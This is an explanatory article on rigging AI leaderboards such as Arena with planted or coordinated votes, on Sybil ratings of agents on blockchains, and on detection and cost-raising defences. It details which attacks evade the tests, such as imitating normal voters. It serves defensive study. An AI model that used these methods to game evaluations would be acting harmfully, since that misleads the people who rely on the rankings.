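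Among the top five models, six of the eight possible one-place moves took between 163 and 903 planted votes, and the other two took 1,236 and 3,125. Each model appears in few of the randomly chosen pairs, so the attacker also had to request many comparisons without voting on them. Moving the second model to first place took 696 votes but about 45,000 comparisons. An account that requests about 65 comparisons for every vote is much easier to notice than the planted votes.

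In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) ran similar simulations on about 100,000 public Arena votes for 55 models. They also assumed that attackers can identify the models, and they included no defences in the basic attacks. Raising a model two or three places took fewer than 2,000 votes, and the largest gain from at most 10,000 votes was 20 places. The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the pool, so larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate but still vulnerable. The average model on Arena's text leaderboard has about 43,000 votes. By a rough calculation, closing a seven-point gap there would take about 900 planted votes for a model that wins half of its votes, if no filter removed any.

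There is no public proof that a campaign has changed Arena's ranking. Arena stated in Huang, Nasr and colleagues' paper that it wasn't aware of any attempt, but this is limited evidence because an operator may not notice a careful campaign. Forum users' claims to have rigged the vote remain unproven. Zhao and colleagues cast automated votes there in 2024, but only as a test.

### Testing one account's history

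An operator can compare an account's votes with what normal voters would have done. Let $P(x_i)$ be the probability that a normal voter would make the account's $i$-th choice. Huang, Nasr and colleagues add up how surprising the choices are:

$$T = -2\sum_i \ln P(x_i)$$

They then simulate many normal voters and flag the account if fewer than 1% of them have a $T$ at least as large as the account's.

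For example, suppose a voter judges 20 contests in which normal voters choose the stronger model 64% of the time. Each vote for the stronger model adds 0.89 to $T$, and each vote for the weaker one adds 2.04. A normal voter averages about 26 in total, while someone who always chooses the weaker model reaches 41.

This sum is useless if every contest is even, because each choice then has a probability of one half and $T$ is the same for everyone. Counting the votes for one model works better there. In 20 even contests involving model A, the chance that an honest voter chooses A at least 18 times is

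$$\frac{190 + 20 + 1}{2^{20}} = 0.0002$$

where the three numbers count the ways to choose A 18, 19 or 20 times.

In the simulations, the likelihood test could identify attackers who always voted for the model they were promoting and voted at random in other contests. It failed against attackers who used the public ranking to imitate normal voters elsewhere. The promoted model appears in so few contests that most of these attackers' votes look normal.

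Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, got similar results when they tested three defences in simulation:

- Suspending accounts that kept making the same choice removed about 80% of the gain from a simple attack.
- The likelihood test worked against some attacks, but its detection rate fell to 20% once the attackers mixed in some normal votes. They gave up less than 15% of their gain in places by doing so.
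- Discarding votes in which a model lost despite a predicted win rate above 70% still left the strongest attacks with gains of six or seven places, compared with about ten in the basic simulation.

The third defence also discards honest upsets, which makes the gaps between models look too wide.

Min and colleagues also showed that votes in contests between other models can raise the promoted model's rank, because a Bradley-Terry fit estimates all the scores together. Fleisig and colleagues therefore suggest looking for accounts whose votes nearly always improve the same model's rank, including votes in contests where it doesn't appear. An honest voter's choices in those contests should help that model about as often as they hurt it.

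### Correcting for many tests

If a million honest voters each have 20 such contests, about 200 of them will choose A at least 18 times, even though the probability for each voter is only 0.0002. The strictest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of any false alarm by the number of tests. For a 5% chance of even one false alarm among a million accounts, the limit per account is $0.05/1{,}000{,}000 = 0.00000005$. An account that voted for A 20 times out of 20 would not be flagged under this limit. It would need 25 straight votes for A, or 77 out of 100. Since most Arena sessions are short, few accounts have records long enough to be flagged.

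An operator can also accept some false alarms and instead limit the share of flags that are wrong. If 1,000 campaign accounts are among the million honest ones, and half of the campaign accounts choose A at least 18 times out of 20, the operator flags 500 campaign accounts and 200 honest ones. About 71% of the flags are then correct. That may be enough to justify reducing an account's weight or examining it more closely, but it is a poor basis for a ban.

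Checking the same account repeatedly raises the chance of flagging an honest user by mistake. Chiang and colleagues compared each vote with earlier votes on the same pair of models and combined the results in a sum. They checked this sum at five points during a user's first 100 votes, chosen at random so that users couldn't plan around them, and divided the significance level by five to allow for the repeated checks.

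Chiang and colleagues tried this on 25 normal users and 25 whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless. At a significance level of 10%, the test caught 13 of the 25 anomalous users and wrongly flagged one normal user. They report 90% "true positive", but this is the share of flagged users who were anomalous, and the test missed almost half of the anomalous users. With only 25 normal users, the actual false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 20%. Someone who repeatedly types "hi" isn't necessarily part of a campaign, so the experiment doesn't show how well the test detects coordination.

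### Publishing slightly wrong scores

To catch attackers who copy the public ranking, Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose adding random noise to the published scores. An attacker who imitates normal voters would then imitate the wrong ones. The operator, who knows the true scores, can compare the two explanations for an account's votes:

$$\Lambda = \prod_i \frac{P_{\text{published}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{true}}(x_i)}$$

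A large $\Lambda$ means the votes fit the published scores better than the true ones. In the simulations, more noise made attackers easier to detect, but it also moved models further from their true places, which makes the leaderboard less useful.

The trade-off looks unfavourable at the top of a leaderboard. Suppose that model A really leads model B by 100 points but the published lead is 40. Honest voters choose A 64% of the time, and an attacker who follows the published scores chooses A 56% of the time. Even with this 60-point error, it takes about 320 of the attacker's votes on average before the evidence favours an attack by 100 to 1. With a 10-point error, it takes about 12,000. Only 34 points separate first place from fifteenth on Arena's text leaderboard, so noise large enough to expose a single account would scramble the rankings there. Smaller errors could help only if the operator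 combined the votes of a group of suspicious accounts.

### Finding groups

An operator can look for coordinated raters by checking what accounts have in common besides their opinions, such as which outputs they rated or when they voted.

Suppose an operator assigns each of 10,000 accounts 50 outputs to rate, chosen at random from a set of 10,000. Two accounts will share 0.25 outputs on average. Any given pair is unlikely to share five or more, but there are 50 million pairs, so about 230 will do so by chance. Eight or more is a better threshold, because fewer than one of the 50 million pairs should share that many by chance. If raters choose what to rate, many will overlap harmlessly on popular outputs, so sharing an obscure output is stronger evidence of coordination.

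Comparing pairs can miss a group whose members each overlap only a little. An operator can instead treat the ratings as a network in which a line connects each rater to each output that they rated. Accounts that concentrate on the same few outputs form a *dense block*. One way to search for such a block is to score a group by its number of ratings divided by its number of raters plus outputs:

1. Start with all the raters and outputs.
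2. Remove the rater or output with the fewest remaining ratings.
3. Repeat until nothing is left.
4. Return the group that had the highest score along the way.

The result always has at least half the highest possible score. If 20 coordinated accounts all rate the same 10 outputs, they produce 200 ratings and a score of $200/30 = 6.7$. If 200 honest accounts each rate three of the 10,000 outputs in the same hour, their network has a score below 1, so the search finds the coordinated block. Over a year, however, the 10,000 accounts in the earlier example produce 500,000 ratings and a score of 25, and the search would return almost the entire network. The search therefore works best on short periods, and coordinated accounts can be harder to find if they spread out their ratings over time.

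On Arena, visitors write their own prompts, so coordinated accounts may not rate the same answers, but the operator can look for bursts of votes. Suppose a model wins 64% of its votes, and 20 new accounts normally vote on it each hour, but in one hour 60 do. News coverage could explain the increase, but honest newcomers should still choose the model about 38 times. The chance that they would choose it 58 or more times is roughly one in a billion. Anonymity makes an influx of fans a less likely explanation, because they can't favour the model by name.

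A different pattern appears when the raters are also competitors. *Fortytwo* describes a network of AI models that rank one another's answers. For each pair, *Fortytwo* (2025) calculates how often model $i$ ranks model $j$ in the top half:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\text{times } i \text{ ranked } j \text{ in the top half}}{\text{rounds in which both took part}}$$

If $c_{ij}$ exceeds a limit $\tau$, the system multiplies the weight of that support by $e^{-\lambda(c_{ij}-\tau)}$. With a limit of 0.7 and a $\lambda$ of 5, a $c_{ij}$ of 0.95 reduces the weight to 29% of its original value. But a model that gives excellent answers should also be in the top half nearly every time. It would be fairer to compare $c_{ij}$ with how often other raters put the same model there.

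### Ratings of AI agents on blockchains

The largest apparent case of coordinated ratings in AI comes from ERC-8004, a public register of AI agents that launched in January 2026. People and programs can use its ratings to decide which agent to pay for a task. The register blocks owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around this by using a new account.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all ratings on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. Every account needs money to pay the network's fees, and the blockchain records who first sent money to the account. They traced these payments back and flagged accounts whose money came from a common source.

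| Blockchain | Raters flagged | Their share of all ratings | Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | Median cost of one rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% | $0.055 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% | $0.0042 |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% | $0.0027 |

For agents rated by both flagged and other accounts, flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the largest groups moved from agent to agent, giving the same scores with the same labels, which looks more like the work of a program than of independent customers.

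Xiong and colleagues had no independent proof of who controlled the accounts, so these percentages don't measure the rate of fraud. For example, people who withdraw money from the same exchange can share a source of funds without knowing each other. But other evidence suggests that few raters were real customers. On Base, only 6.2% of raters had ever made the kind of transfer needed to pay an agent in the digital currency USDC. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence of a payment or a task.

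Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting the influence of each funding source instead of each account. This would reduce a campaign's effect without proving that any particular account belongs to it, but honest people who share a funding source would also lose influence.

### Honest groups that vote alike

Raters who share a language can look much like a coordinated campaign. If a Hungarian newspaper recommends a leaderboard, hundreds of new accounts from the same country may appear within hours and prefer the one model that writes good Hungarian.

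Fleisig and colleagues show how much such a group could affect rankings. They added as many as 10,000 votes with prompts in the language that suited a model best, copying the results of real votes so that each added vote reflected a real voter's preference. Reka Core rose from 33rd place to 18th with Hungarian prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B from 38th to 23rd with Croatian ones. These gains are probably too large, because a language needed only 20 votes to qualify and a model's best result among about 40 languages is partly luck. Copying the same votes thousands of times amplifies the effect of that luck.

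Raters who agree may be honest or coordinated, so the operator can check whether their preference depends on the answers. Hungarian speakers who like a model for its Hungarian should lose most of that preference when they write in English, whereas coordinated raters would favour the model in both languages. This check would not detect coordinated raters who use only Hungarian prompts.

A control sample gives stronger evidence. Suppose the group chose model A in 80% of its votes, and verified Hungarian speakers judge 200 of the same comparisons without seeing the model names or the group's votes. If the verified speakers choose A in 78% of cases, the group's votes probably reflect real quality. If they choose it in 50%, something other than the answers explains the group's votes. The standard error is about 3 to 3.5 percentage points, so 200 comparisons are enough to tell these cases apart.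 Verified raters who don't speak Hungarian could make an honest community look suspicious.

The group's votes can distort the score even if they are all sincere. Suppose that 500 Hungarian votes, 80% of them for A, join 1,000 other votes that are evenly split. A's share rises to 60%, a lead of 70 rating points. If Hungarian speakers make up 1% of the target population, post-stratification reduces A's share to 50.3% and its lead to 2 points. The correction works the same way whether the votes come from a community or from a campaign that stays within one language, so the operator doesn't have to decide between the two. It would also help when a company asks its satisfied customers to vote.

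Fleisig and colleagues suggest giving all groups of prompts equal weight. This would prevent large groups from dominating the score but make small ones easy targets. If 40 languages had equal weight, a campaign could control a fortieth of the score by outnumbering the few people who write prompts in Scots. Weights based on the target population avoid this problem.

### Making a campaign expensive

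Since a careful campaign may escape every test, operators also try to make one expensive. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate the cost of a campaign as

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons or votes, $m$ is the number that one account may make, and $\lceil N/m \rceil$ is the number of accounts, rounded up. The last term is the one-time cost of a program that recognises the promoted model's answers, which they put at up to $440. Without limits, one account is enough and this is almost the entire cost.

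The table applies the formula to the 45,000 comparisons that moved the second model to first place. The prices per account are assumptions, and the figures exclude small costs per action.

| Rule | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1 | $440 |
| 100 comparisons per account, $2 per account | 450 | $1,340 |
| 20 comparisons per account, $5 per account | 2,250 | $11,690 |
| Each prompt counts only once | 1 | $99,000 |

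The last row uses Huang, Nasr and colleagues' estimate that preparing the program for each new prompt costs about $2.20. This barrier is much weaker against a company promoting its own model, because the company can recognise that model's answers more easily.

Requiring people to log in raises the price of an account, particularly if each account needs a phone number or an established profile. Most honest people already have these, so they would pay little, but like other identity checks, a login requirement may change who votes and how they vote. A limit on the number of comparisons would affect few honest visitors if it is well above normal use. The limit should include comparisons that receive no vote, because an attacker skips most comparisons.

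At the time of the paper, Arena was adding logins and reCAPTCHA to its existing defences. Huang, Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough money could get past any such measure by hiring many people to vote in ways that look normal.

### Copies of the same model

Companies can also influence a ranking through the models they submit, without planting any votes. If a company enters two identical models and each gets 1,000 votes, the higher of the two scores will be about 6 points too high on average. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, call this the "lottery ticket" effect and prove that a company can benefit from it even if every voter is honest and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly.

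Their remedy requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict that ranking, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters two copies of a model and ranks copy 1 above copy 2. If copy 1 scores 1,003 and copy 2 scores 1,012 by luck, both receive 1,003. If copy 1 scores higher, both keep their scores, but copy 1 would have had about the same chance of a high score without copy 2. The company therefore gains almost nothing from the second entry. The rule works only if the operator knows which models belong to the same company.

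Private testing is a documented practice with a similar effect, though it is not evidence of coordinated voting. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on Arena and that companies could choose which scores to disclose. If 27 equally good variants had 1,000 votes each, the best score would be about 22 points too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the bias "vanishes rapidly" as new votes come in, and said it would state explicitly that every provider may test several variants. New votes correct the chosen model's score only if the old votes lose their influence or become a small part of the total.

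Adding copies of other models can also raise a target model's rank. Fleisig and colleagues added ten copies of whichever model benefited the target most, typically one that the target beats but its rivals lose to, and raised some models by up to 15 places. This works because real results deviate from the Bradley-Terry model, and each copy adds more results that favour the target. If results followed Bradley-Terry exactly, the copies would make no lasting difference.

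As a defence, Fleisig and colleagues give more weight to wins by models that rank highly in direct contests. This reduced the largest gain from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose from 2.74 to 2.81. Limiting the number of similar models that anyone can submit is simpler, and it doesn't change how honest votes count toward the score.

### Scores that require agreement across viewpoints

Community Notes, a feature of the social network X, uses a score that is hard for one group to control. Contributors write notes to add context to misleading posts, and others rate whether the notes are helpful. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both rate it well. The model predicts user $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

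$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the viewpoints of the user and the note. The user is more likely to approve if $f_u$ and $f_n$ have the same sign. The term $i_n$ is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint, and *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) uses it as its measure of quality. The model learns all these numbers from the ratings alone, by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. The penalty is heavier on $i_n$ than on the viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint where possible.

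Suppose that 900 users have a viewpoint of 1, 100 have a viewpoint of -1, all are equally generous, and $\mu$ is 0.5. Ignoring the penalty, two notes could get these scores:

| | Approval in the larger group | Approval in the smaller group | Overall approval | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Helpfulness $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 90% | 10% | 82% | 0.4 | 0 |
| Note B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0 | 0.25 |

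Note A has more approval overall, but Note B gets the higher score. If 1,000 coordinated accounts with the larger group's viewpoint approve of Note A, its overall approval rises to 91%, but its helpfulness rises only to 0.03 because the model attributes nearly all of the extra approval to viewpoint.

The method is most vulnerable to accounts that imitate the smaller group of raters. If 100 coordinated accounts first build up a rating history that resembles the smaller group's and then approve of Note A, the note's helpfulness rises to 0.23, almost as high as Note B's. The method makes a campaign slower and harder to prepare, but each account that passes as a member of the smaller group has more influence because fewer raters share that group's viewpoint.

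An AI company could rate outputs with the Community Notes model if each output had several raters and each rater had judged several outputs. Arena's votes don't meet the first condition. The score would also show which answers appeal to people with different tastes instead of which answers most users prefer. If 60% of users love an answer and 40% dislike it, its approval rate is 60%, but the model could give it a low score.

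X now applies this system to notes written by AI, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed. Under that proposal, both people and AI models write notes, but only people rate them. According to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), human contributors still decide which notes appear.

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI note writer on X. Of its notes, 13.07% were rated "helpful", compared with 18.02% of human notes, and 1.12% were rated "not helpful", compared with 4.13%. The average helpfulness scores were nearly equal, at 0.25 and 0.24. The AI writer submitted its notes later, so they received fewer ratings, which X's algorithm penalises. Its lower share of "helpful" notes therefore doesn't prove that its notes were worse.

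Keeping AI out of the rating stage also avoids one kind of unplanned agreement between raters. A thousand accounts that run the same AI model would tend to make the same mistakes, so a test for coordination could flag them even if their owners had never been in contact.
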